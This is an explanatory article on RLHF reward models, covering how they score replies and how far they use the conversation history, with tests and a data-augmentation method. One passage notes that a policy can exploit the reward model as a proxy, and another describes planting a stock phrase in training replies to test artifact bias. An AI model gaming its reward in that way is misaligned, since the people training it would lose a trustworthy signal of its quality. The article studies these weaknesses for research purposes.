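# Reward Models That Give More Weight to the Conversation in RLHF

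## How a reward model scores a reply in a conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as a fitting tone, the right amount of detail, and when to refuse. They first use the judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number. They then train the language model to produce replies that get high numbers. The number ought to depend on the conversation as well as the reply, but papers including *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argue that the conversation has too little influence on it.

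### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the textbook account, which has three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Second, they collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimise the language model, now called the policy. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. Current models also go through other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but RLHF still dominates the part that Lambert calls preference fine-tuning.

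A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation. A person or an AI model labels one as better (the chosen reply) and the other as worse (the rejected reply). The label does not record why the chosen reply was preferred or by how much.

In the third step, the reward model's weights stay frozen. The policy chooses hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) and receives the reward model's score only after the last one, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out. Developers usually subtract a penalty from that reward, a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the fine-tuned model it started from. The penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities drift from the original ones. Without it, the policy can exploit the reward model, which is only a proxy for human judgment.

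Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in this role, uses another network, the critic, to predict the reward. PPO raises the probability of tokens in replies whose reward is higher than predicted and lowers it in replies whose reward is lower. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer alternative, drops the critic, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) notes. It instead compares each reply with a group of others to the same conversation.

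A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N replies to one conversation and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This changes no weights, but it takes N generations for each reply returned. Researchers like it as a test because it takes little compute and shows the effect of the reward model's ranking without the noise of a training run.

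To compare two policies, a judge reads one reply from each to the same conversation and declares a win, a loss or a tie. The win rate is wins divided by wins plus losses. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) reports 39 wins, 40 ties and 21 losses per 100 comparisons between a PPO-trained policy and a model with supervised fine-tuning only, for a win rate of 65 percent (39 out of 60). The same results give 59 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and 39 percent if ties are included in the denominator, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the tie count.

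### History, final query and context

Suppose a user writes that her son is allergic to peanuts and asks for a quick dinner. The assistant suggests rice noodles with vegetables. The user replies, "Good. What sauce should I make?" This last message is the final query, and the reward model scores the reply to it. The two turns before the final query are the history. The history and the final query together are the context.

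A recipe for satay, a peanut sauce, answers the final query, and only the conversation history rules it out. A reward model that compared replies only with the final query would look competent on most questions but would fail on this one.

Published work does not consistently distinguish between the prompt, the history and the context. Papers on reward models mostly write x for the context and call it the prompt, whether it is one question or twenty turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, defines the history at a given turn as all queries and replies up to and including the current query, which is the whole context. A claim that a method improves the use of "context" may therefore concern only the user's last message, and often the data contain little else. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) analysed 10,160 contexts from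 the training part of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated replies, and 7,207 of them (71%) have a single turn, so there is no earlier conversation to use.

### The standard reward model

The usual design starts from an existing language model, which takes the context and the reply as one token sequence: a start marker, the context, a separator, the reply, and an end marker. For multi-turn conversations, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pass in the turns in order, using each model's chat format, with the scored reply as the last assistant turn. If a sequence is longer than 4,096 tokens, they cut it on the right, which removes the end of the reply. Cutting on the left instead removes the oldest history, which no training objective can recover.

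A decoder-only transformer, the architecture of most chat models, processes the sequence and produces a vector for every token, its hidden state. A language model would turn these vectors into predictions of the next token. The reward model has a small linear layer in place of that machinery, and the layer takes only the hidden state of the last real token (padding does not count):

r(x, y) = W · h_last

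Here x is the context, y is the reply, h_last is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and W is a row of weights of the same length. The result is one number, the score. Information that the reward model extracts from the conversation and the reply can affect the score only through h_last.

Training uses a model of paired comparisons that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Lambert derives the loss from it in a few lines. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and a judge picks i over j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this fraction into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model supplies the r's. Maximising the likelihood of the labels then amounts to minimising, for each preference pair,

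loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

If the chosen reply scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3, the gap is 1.2, the model assigns the human choice a probability of σ(1.2), or about 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1.2, the probability is 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.77 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.23 for the correctly ordered one, so the wrongly ordered pair has more effect on the weights. Pairs that the model already separates widely in the right order have almost no effect. Lambert adds that developers commonly train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

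The network processes the two replies of a pair in separate runs. They meet only in the subtraction.

### Attention, and why the last token matters

The transformer moves information between tokens by attention. Each layer computes three vectors from every token's current representation: a query (unrelated to the user's final query), a key and a value. To update token t, the layer takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each token i and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax then turns the results into weights by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to 1. The attention output for token t is the average of the tokens' values under those weights. For example, scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned projections.

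A decoder-only model adds a causal mask, which sets the products for all tokens after t to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights zero, so token t can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens in the reply can therefore attend to the whole context, but tokens in the context cannot attend to the reply. Some other architectures remove this limit.

A reward model computes the score from the last token's hidden state, and the last token is the only one that can attend to the entire sequence. In the final layer, the other tokens' attention has no effect on the reward, because nothing later uses the result. Chan and colleagues therefore took the last token's attention in the last layer and averaged it over the heads. They wanted to spread the reward over the tokens of the reply, so they dropped the weights on the context and rescaled the rest.

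Attention share is the fraction of a token's attention that falls on a given stretch of the input, calculated by adding up the attention weights on that stretch. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) calculates it this way for language models that generate text. If 20 percent of the last token's attention falls on the context, the context's attention share is 0.2. Attention share doesn't measure the context's full influence, because information from the context can also reach the last token through the reply. In an earlier layer, the word "peanut" in the reply may have taken in information from the word "allergic" in the context. The last token can then get information about the conflict from the reply without attending directly to the context.

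### Three parts of a reward

Whatever happens inside the network, its output is a function of context and reply, and one can write any such function as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

The first term depends only on the context. Some conversations get higher scores than others whatever the reply. The second term, b(y), is the context-free score, which a reply gets in any conversation for features such as length, a warm tone or tidy formatting. The third term covers whatever depends on the combination of context and reply, such as a peanut sauce being bad for this family.

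Put the sum into the Bradley–Terry loss and the gap between two replies becomes

[ b(y_chosen) − b(y_rejected) ] + [ c(x, y_chosen) − c(x, y_rejected) ]

The term a(x) cancels because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove more generally that adding any function of the prompt to a reward model's score leaves the loss, the accuracy on preference pairs and every best-of-N choice unchanged. GRPO's comparison within a group also removes a(x). The term matters when someone pools replies to different prompts, for example to filter a dataset by score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30 percent of replies to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated replies to the same prompt. Although no ranking within a prompt changed, the replies selected after the subtraction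 had lower human ratings for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

If the context changes but the two replies stay the same, the b bracket doesn't change, because b does not depend on the context. If the gap changes sign, so that the better reply becomes the worse one (a preference reversal), the c bracket must have caused the change.

The sauce example shows how this can go wrong. Reply one is a long, well-formatted satay recipe, and reply two is a single line suggesting soy sauce with ginger. The two contexts are identical, including the final query, except that the user has said her son loves peanuts in one and is allergic to them in the other. The scores below are invented for illustration.

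| Context | Reply | a(x) | b(y) | c(x, y) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves peanuts | Satay | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Loves peanuts | Soy and ginger | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Allergic | Satay | −0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Allergic | Soy and ginger | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The c column correctly favours satay by 1 point for the child who loves peanuts and the other sauce by 1 point for the child who is allergic. But the satay recipe starts 2.5 points ahead on length and polish, so the reward model ranks it first both times, by 3.5 points and then by 1.5. Although the network computes the correct preference, best-of-N would still select the satay recipe for the allergic child.

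Someone who looked only at the satay recipe might miss the fault, because its reward drops from 4.5 to 2.0 when the allergy appears. But more than half of that drop comes from a(x), which lowers both replies' rewards equally, so a change in one reply's reward with the context is not evidence that the ranking has changed.

Training on ordinary data may never correct the error. Mao and colleagues observe that a dataset covers a tiny part of all possible replies, so a given pair of replies typically occurs with only one context. The loss falls as the score gap between the two replies grows, whether the gap comes from b or c. If the data contain only the child who loves peanuts, the 2.5 points from b already reduce the loss to 0.08. The remaining slope is also 0.08, compared with 0.5 for a model that scores the replies equally, so further training on the pair does little to teach the model about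 peanuts. If the same two replies also appeared with the allergic child and the opposite label, b could not satisfy both labels, and only c could reduce both losses.

The split needs a convention, since any function of the reply can be moved between b and c. Mao and colleagues, who work with two parts called prompt-free and prompt-related reward, define the context-free gap between two replies as the number that, when subtracted from the reward gap in every context, leaves an average preference of exactly one half. In the sauce example, with both contexts equally likely, that number is 2.5, the same as in the table. Defining b(y) as a reply's average reward over contexts can mislead, because the loss never ties the scale of scores in one context to the scale in another. In their counterexample, one reply scores 1,000,000 against 0 in a thousandth of all contexts, and 0 against 1 in the rest.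 Its average is about 1,000 and the other reply's is about 1, although the other reply scores higher in 99.9 percent of contexts.

The terms describe behaviour and need not correspond to separate parts of the network. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward model may not add its components. If a model multiplied relevance by length, its score could still be split into b and c, but length would affect both. They therefore do not use their estimate of the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

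Finally, c(x, y) can depend on either part of the context. Mao and colleagues built a set of preference reversals from SHP, a public preference dataset, by adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for the shortest possible response (or the longest, if the chosen reply was the shorter one) and swapping the labels. SHP prompts are single posts, so the added sentence is part of the final query, whereas the peanut allergy came up two turns earlier. A reward model can therefore get every length reversal right and still give the higher score to the reply that recommends satay.

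## Testing whether a reward model uses the conversation

To find out whether a reward model uses the conversation, a tester has to change the conversation and compare the scores. The result can depend heavily on the type of change. Deleting a question may seem to have little effect on a reward model, yet replacing it with a different question can remove most of the model's ability to judge responses. Only a few published tests separate the effect of the history from that of the final query.

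### Deleting the start of the context

In the simplest test, Dou and colleagues trained a standard reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, for one pass over HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 161,000 training pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness. They then deleted more and more of the context from the validation pairs, starting from the beginning, and gave the model the reply with whatever context was left.

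| Share of context removed | Accuracy on preference pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Removing the first half of the context lowers the model's accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, or about one pair in 800. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The model keeps 84 percent of its advantage over guessing when nine tenths of the context is removed, and 54 percent when almost all of it is. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and bases its scores mostly on the reply.

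The curve supports the narrower claim that the model makes some use of the words just before the reply, while the earlier history has only a weak effect. Deletion starts at the beginning of the conversation, so the final query is removed last. In a conversation of 300 tokens, removing 90 percent leaves 30 tokens, which is enough to hold many final queries in full, and removing 97 percent leaves nine, which is only part of one. Accuracy falls by 3.5 points over the first 90 percent of the context and by another 6.6 over the next 7 percent. If the model scored replies alone, accuracy would not change as context was removed.

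The small drop in accuracy when the history is removed has two possible explanations. The model may ignore earlier turns, or earlier turns may rarely determine which HH-RLHF reply is better. In the second case, even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy without them. Suppose the history decides 5 percent of the pairs and the model gets all of those right. Without the history, it would have to guess on those pairs, get half of them right, and lose only 2.5 points. An average over ordinary data can't distinguish this model from one that never uses the history.

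### Removing the question or swapping it

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question altogether. Their reward models score solutions to mathematics problems and were trained on correct/incorrect labels, not preference pairs, so the results carry over to RLHF only by analogy. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and Xu and colleagues used the last step's score. The problems have no earlier turns, so the experiment concerns only the final query.

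Each reward model picked the best of N solutions under three conditions: with the original question, with no question, and with a question that belonged to another solution. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. A 7B Qwen model generated the solutions for the Skywork reward models, and a 1B Llama model generated them for the other two.

| Reward model | N | No reward model | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
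|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 ORM, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 PRM, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Skywork rows can show only a small effect from removing or changing the question, because the reward model adds just two or three points even with the right one. The Llama rows are more informative because the outcome reward model adds 10.4 points with the right question. With no question it still adds 7.4 points, most of that gain. With the wrong question, results are slightly worse than with no reward model.

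Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and hardly need the problem. The last column makes that hard to fully accept, since a wrong question could not affect the scores of a model that ignored questions. A more likely explanation is that a worked solution repeats most of the problem, including the quantities, the units and what to solve for. Deleting the question then removes little information, while swapping in another question contradicts the solution. Xu and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that replacing only the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the whole question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

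Ordinary replies also echo the conversation, though less thoroughly, so the deletion test on HH-RLHF has the same weakness. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out another problem with deletion in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A model trained on complete inputs has never seen one with a part missing, so the tester cannot tell whether its behavior reflects how it uses that part or only how it responds to unfamiliar text.

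Their alternative is to take the missing part from another example. They tested this on tasks with paired inputs, such as natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For each example on which the model predicted a relation, they substituted five premises drawn at random from other examples and counted how often the prediction changed. It should nearly always change, because a random premise has nothing to do with the hypothesis. They checked 50 such combinations by hand for each of ten datasets, and this assumption held in 92 to 100 percent of cases.

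The score gap between two replies is useful even in a borrowed context, where both are off-topic, the reward model has no label for "unrelated", and no one can say what the correct gap would be. If the chosen reply leads by 2 points in its own conversation and by about 2 points in each of twenty borrowed ones, the lead comes from b(y), the context-free score. Averaging the gap over many borrowed contexts gives a rough estimate of the context-free gap that Mao and colleagues define.

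### Editing the conversation under a fixed reply

Pairing a reply with a context borrowed from another conversation produces an unnatural exchange. Carefully editing the original context keeps the conversation natural and changes only whether the reply suits it. Dou and colleagues describe two cases of such edits, which they scored with their model trained on HH-RLHF.

In the first example, a user who is planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching. The reply recommends preparing meals in advance, trying new recipes and eating a variety of whole foods. It gets a reward of 3.06. Dou and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that the user has environmental reasons and ends by asking for other ways to reduce her environmental impact. The same reply gets 2.91, although it mostly doesn't answer the new question. Dou and colleagues changed both the history and the final query, so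 the example doesn't show which of the two had too little effect on the reward.

The other case is more informative about the model's use of history. A user has said that he needs a laptop for work and browsing. He asks for a few laptops "suitable for everyday office work", and a reply listing three gaming machines gets a reward of 1.52. When the final query asks only for "a few more laptops", the reward rises to 2.36, although the earlier turns still say what the laptop is for. The model seems to have penalised gaming laptops less when only the history stated the laptop's purpose than when the final query did too.

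The drop from 3.06 to 2.91 is risky to take at face value, because preference training does not fix a(x), the part of the score that depends only on the conversation. The model could have failed to account for the edit, or it could have scored the reply much lower while a(x) was higher for the new conversation. For that reason, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measures errors on the difference between two replies' scores.

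Scoring a second reply in both conversations resolves this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply about cutting food waste scores 2.00 in the original diet conversation. If it scores 3.50 after the edit, the meal-planning reply goes from leading by 1.06 to trailing by 0.59. The model then ranks the two replies correctly, even though the meal-planning reply's own reward barely moved. If the food-waste reply instead scores 1.85 after the edit, the meal-planning reply still leads by 1.06, and the model has missed the change. The published figures are compatible with both outcomes. The same doubt applies to the larger drop, from 2.89 to 1.57, that Dou and colleagues report for their improved reward model on the same edit.

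### Reversing the preference

Preference reversals build the second reply into the test, and only c(x, y) can make the model switch.

Dou and colleagues used the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set, which Pitis and colleagues generated with GPT-4 Turbo. One item asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The user is a student who is either writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition, depending on the scenario. One reply focuses on vitamins and the history of the dish, and the other focuses on sales. When the scenario changed, the reward model trained on HH-RLHF switched to the correct reply in 19 percent of cases and kept preferring the same reply in the other 81 percent.

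The 81 percent is the share of items on which the model got at least one of the two judgments wrong, not its error rate on single judgments. A model that ignores the scenario prefers the same reply both times, so it gets exactly one of the two judgments right. If every failure in the experiment was of this kind, the model got both judgments right on 19 percent of items and one right on the other 81 percent, so about 60 percent of its single judgments were right.

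Put that way, the figure can be compared with what Pitis and colleagues found for two public reward models on the same scenarios. UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, was right 77 percent of the time, and a 7B reward model based on Mistral was right 75 percent of the time. Both scored close to 50 percent without the scenario, as they should. People agreed with 95 percent of the labels in a check of 100 items. When the context was a short statement of what to look for, such as verified nutritional facts, the two models reached 88 and 87 percent. The 81 percent failure rate comes from one reward model trained on one dataset, and standard training elsewhere has given better results. The cause of the difference is unknown because the models differ in both training data and base model, and Dou and colleagues do not say how they inserted the scenario into the input.

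RPR is also a favourable test for the public models. Pitis and colleagues designed the set so that neither reply is better until the context is known, so the context-free gap is small and a modest c(x, y) is enough to decide. In a harder test, they took pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and added an instruction to the prompt saying that the user wants examples of bad answers, so poor responses should get higher ratings. Agreement with the original labels should then fall far below 50 percent, but it fell only from 77 to 72 percent for UltraRM and from 78 to 65 percent for the Mistral model. With an instruction to rate at random, which should bring agreement to 50 percent, the two models stayed at 72 and 67 percent. In these pairs one reply is often simply better written, and the instruction has to outweigh that difference in quality. The instruction is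 also unlike most of a reward model's training data, so these figures probably exaggerate the fault for ordinary requests.

Counting switches hides the difference between a model that doesn't register the context and one that registers it too weakly. The raw scores show it. Let D₁ be the gap between reply A and reply B in the first context, and D₂ the gap between the same replies in the second. Then

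context-free part = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

context-dependent part = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

In the peanut sauce example, satay's leads of 3.5 and 1.5 points give a context-free part of 2.5 and a context-dependent part of 1.0. The preference switches correctly only if the context-dependent part is positive and larger than the absolute value of the context-free part. This model fails because 1.0 is less than 2.5, but its scores do respond to the allergy. A model whose context-dependent part was zero would need a different remedy.

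RPR does not test whether a reward model uses conversation history, which matters for multi-turn systems. Its conversations have a single turn, and the scenario is added to the prompt. The length reversals of Mao and colleagues do not test the use of history either.

### What attention maps can show

Dou and colleagues also looked inside the network. On HH-RLHF validation data they divided the context into five equal segments and averaged the attention shares over groups of four layers, up to layer 28 of 32. They report that only a small share falls on the context, which is true: between 5 and 22 percent, depending on the layers. But the reply gets between 6 and 20 percent. The rest, 60 to 89 percent, falls on two marker tokens, one at the start of the input and one between context and reply. In six of the seven groups of layers the context gets at least as much attention as the reply. If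 a small share were proof of neglect, this reward model would be neglecting the reply too. (A context is often longer than a reply, so its share per token may well be lower.)

They then compared the model's attention on pairs it judged correctly and pairs it judged incorrectly, using RMB, a reward model benchmark with data unlike the training set. They conclude that the model attends more to the context when it is right. The attention maps don't support this. In every row of both maps, the values for the ten segments of the context add up to about 1, so the maps show how attention is distributed within the context but not how much attention the context receives in total.

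This attention is distributed differently on correctly and incorrectly judged pairs. In the first 16 layers, the opening fifth of the context gets 27 to 37 percent of it on correctly judged pairs and 15 to 18 percent on incorrectly judged ones. In the first 12 layers, the final tenth gets 12 to 14 percent on correctly judged pairs and 17 to 24 percent on incorrectly judged ones. Both differences nearly disappear from layer 21 on. This fits the idea that the model misjudges pairs when it concentrates on the end of the conversation, but the same pattern would appear if pairs with important information near the start were easier to judge.

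Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that one could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that weights constructed after training for single examples are weak evidence about what a model learns in training, and they showed that a simpler model did poorly when it had to rely on such weights. Both papers studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and a reward model with 32 layers is even harder to interpret.

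A token's contribution to the attention output depends on both its weight and its value vector. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is near zero, while one with a small weight can matter a lot if its value vector is large. This may be why so much attention can rest on marker tokens without harm. The context can also reach the last token indirectly, through the reply, as the allergy example showed. An attention map suggests where to look, but evidence of cause requires an intervention, such as changing the text or blocking attention to one segment, and a measurement of how the gap between two replies' scores changes. Training a model to attend more to the context, as Dou and colleagues went on to do, is also an intervention, but it changes the rest of the network along with the attention.

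### Where the shortcut may come from

Dou and colleagues attribute the fault to where useful information appears in the training data. They took HH-RLHF conversations with more than 300 tokens of context and split each context into ten equal segments. They then showed GPT-4o the full context and both replies, and asked whether each segment was relevant to judging the replies. They checked a small number of its answers against labelled data. Relevant segments appeared throughout the context but were concentrated towards the end.

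People mostly reply to what someone has just said. The argument is that a reward model trained on such data can lower its loss by using the last part of the context, and learning to use the rest would reduce the loss only a little more. The model would then miss the occasional early fact that determines which response is better.

A bias towards the final query explains why the history has little effect better than it explains the RPR failures, because in RPR the deciding scenario is part of the only prompt and such a bias would do no obvious harm. Mao and colleagues observed that a given pair of replies seldom appears under more than one context, which could account for both. Both explanations could be true of the same model, but neither has been tested directly on history. Dou and colleagues considered building a dataset with relevant information spread evenly over the context but judged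 it too expensive, so the link between position and neglect remains a correlation. An easier way to test it during evaluation is to move one deciding fact back through a conversation, turn by turn, and see when the model's preference stops depending on it.

### A reply-only baseline and a short protocol

All these tests need a baseline, and the natural one is a second reward model trained in the same way on the replies alone. Its accuracy shows how well a model can predict the labels without the conversation.

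Researchers on natural language inference have used such baselines for years, and their experience suggests caution in interpreting them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model trained on full examples mostly used the premise even when it could have relied on a shortcut in the hypothesis. On SNLI, a large dataset for the task, a model trained on hypotheses alone got 70 percent right, far above chance with three possible labels, and the model trained on full examples got 91 percent. To test whether the full model had learned the same shortcut, they took examples that a shortcut could solve, left the hypothesis unchanged, and rewrote the premise by hand until the correct label changed. On 300 such edits, the full model was right 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six possible label changes,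 and 42 percent of the time for the change from neutral to entailment.

Elazar and colleagues tested more datasets and models and found that some models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. A strong reply-only baseline is therefore a reason to run the reversal test, but it cannot replace the test.

For a reward model meant for conversations, a workable protocol is the following.

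1. Train three reward models from the same base model with the same settings: one on replies alone, one on the final query and the reply, and one on the full context. If the second and third have the same accuracy on held-out pairs, either the labels do not depend on the history or the training has failed to teach its use.
2. Take the full-context model and delete the history in whole turns, keeping the final query intact. Then replace the history with one from another conversation. Record the change in the gap between the two replies as well as the accuracy.
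3. Write at least 200 reversals in which the final query decides and 200 in which only the history does, with an identical final query in both versions. Have people who don't know the intended answer label them. At 200 items the standard error of a success rate near one half is about 3.5 points, so smaller sets will not separate similar models.
4. Count the items with both judgments right, one right and none right, separately for the two sets, and compute the context-free and context-dependent parts of each gap. A reply-only model cannot get both right, so its rate on this test is zero.
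5. For some of the history reversals, move the deciding fact to different turns while keeping the length of the conversation the same.
6. Look at attention last, on the items that failed, and confirm any suspicion by editing or blocking the segment in question.

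## Building preference pairs in which the conversation decides

A reward model can fit most ordinary preference data without learning much about the conversation. Both replies in a pair are usually on topic, because a person or a model wrote them for the same prompt. The model can therefore often predict the label from the replies alone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *RRM*. If the chosen reply is longer in 80 percent of pairs, a model that only counts tokens gets 80 percent of the labels right. In the 700,000 public pairs they used for training, the chosen reply was longer about 60 percent of the time.

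Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another limitation in *MUSIC*. In most public datasets, the two conversations in a multi-turn pair are identical up to the last reply, because annotators can compare two replies much faster than two long conversations. Li and colleagues argue that reward models learn too little from such pairs about consistency and the use of earlier turns.

Two replies in a preference pair can follow the same conversation and still test whether the reward model uses it. The satay recipe and the soy and ginger suggestion are such a pair, because the earlier turns determine which is better. Ordinary data collection isn't designed to produce these pairs, but a developer can add them without changing the network.

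### Borrowing replies from other conversations

Liu and colleagues make new pairs out of existing ones, without further annotation or generated text. They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. Each example and its partners have six replies between them, three chosen and three rejected. For each example, they keep its own context and form all 15 possible pairs of these replies, one of which is the original pair.

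Suppose the example is the question about a sauce for the allergic child. The chosen reply suggests soy and ginger, and the rejected reply is the long satay recipe. The example's two partners are a question about a punctured bicycle tyre and a request for help with a cover letter.

| Replies compared under the sauce question | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Soy and ginger against satay | 1 | Soy and ginger wins, as in the original data |
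| Either sauce against any of the four borrowed replies | 8 | The sauce wins |
| Two of the four borrowed replies | 6 | Tie |

In the eight pairs that compare a reply about a sauce with a borrowed reply, winners and losers come from the same pool of replies, so the longer one wins only half the time. If the longer reply wins the original pair 80 percent of the time, it wins about 53 percent of the time across all nine pairs that have a winner.

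The ties act on the context-free score more directly. The sauce replies also serve as partners for other examples, so satay and soy and ginger appear together under, say, a question about tax returns, with the label "tie". A tie has a target probability of one half, and for a standard reward model the loss becomes

loss = −½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap)

which is smallest at a gap of zero. Neither sauce helps with a tax return, so the gap there consists almost entirely of satay's 2.5-point lead in b(y). A gap of 2.5 gives a loss of 1.33, compared with a minimum of 0.69, and training therefore shrinks the lead. Once it falls below 1 point, the model's existing 1-point preference for the safe sauce is enough to rank the two correctly for the allergic child.

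Liu and colleagues justify the labels with a causal graph. The prompt and the two replies determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one reply serves the prompt. The replies alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. The label depends on S, but ordinary data cannot always show whether it also depends on A. If better replies are always longer, in proportion to S, then a model predicts the same labels whether it relies on S, on A or on any mixture of the two.

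The added pairs weaken this link. The ties keep two replies fixed and change the prompt, which changes S but not A. Other pairs keep an on-topic reply as the winner and vary the off-topic loser, which changes A but not the label. The full mixture still contains the original pairs, however, and in those the artifact predicts the label as well as before. Liu and colleagues' claim that a model trained on the mixture has no causal path from A to the label is therefore too strong.

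Many of the added pairs are also too easy. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary model, ran it on a random half of the added pairs (about 4.9 million), and kept only those on which its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the originals, so only about 35 percent of the tested additions were kept. The ordinary model already judged the rest nearly correctly, which suggests that a reply on the wrong topic is easy to spot.

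They then trained Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, separately on the original pairs and on the enlarged set. Unlike a standard reward model, their model takes both replies at once and outputs the letter A or B for the winner. The trained models had the following accuracies on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better reply is known.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
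|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With borrowed replies | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The largest gain was 14 points on Chat Hard, which also improved by 6.5 points in a smaller 2B model. Reasoning got worse in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that it fell in the smaller model because the quality of reasoning partly doesn't depend on context. This is plausible, since a solution with an arithmetic mistake is worse than a correct one whatever the question. Labelling the two as a tie under an unrelated prompt teaches the model to ignore the mistake.

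To see the effect on policies, they had Gemma generate five replies to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reinforcement learning loop. The comparison includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates a reward for length from a reward for quality. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version estimates the result for answers of equal length. MT-Bench grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10.

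| Reward model behind the policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 33.5% | 41.1% | 8.02 | 6.33 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.66 | 8.13 |
| Borrowed replies, no ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.65 | 8.21 |
| Borrowed replies and ties | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.70 | 7.87 |

The length-controlled win rate rises by 19 points but the raw one by only 2, while the average answer shrinks from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so much of the improvement is a correction for length. On the second turn of MT-Bench, the only multi-turn measure here, ODIN does better than the full method although it corrects only for length, and the full method does better without the ties. These results give no evidence that the borrowed replies taught the model to use the conversation history.

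The method also works against artifacts other than length. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen replies in the training data, then inserted it at random into candidates for best-of-N selection. The reward model trained with borrowed replies selected fewer candidates containing the phrase than the ordinary reward model did. A similar test with an emoji had the same result.

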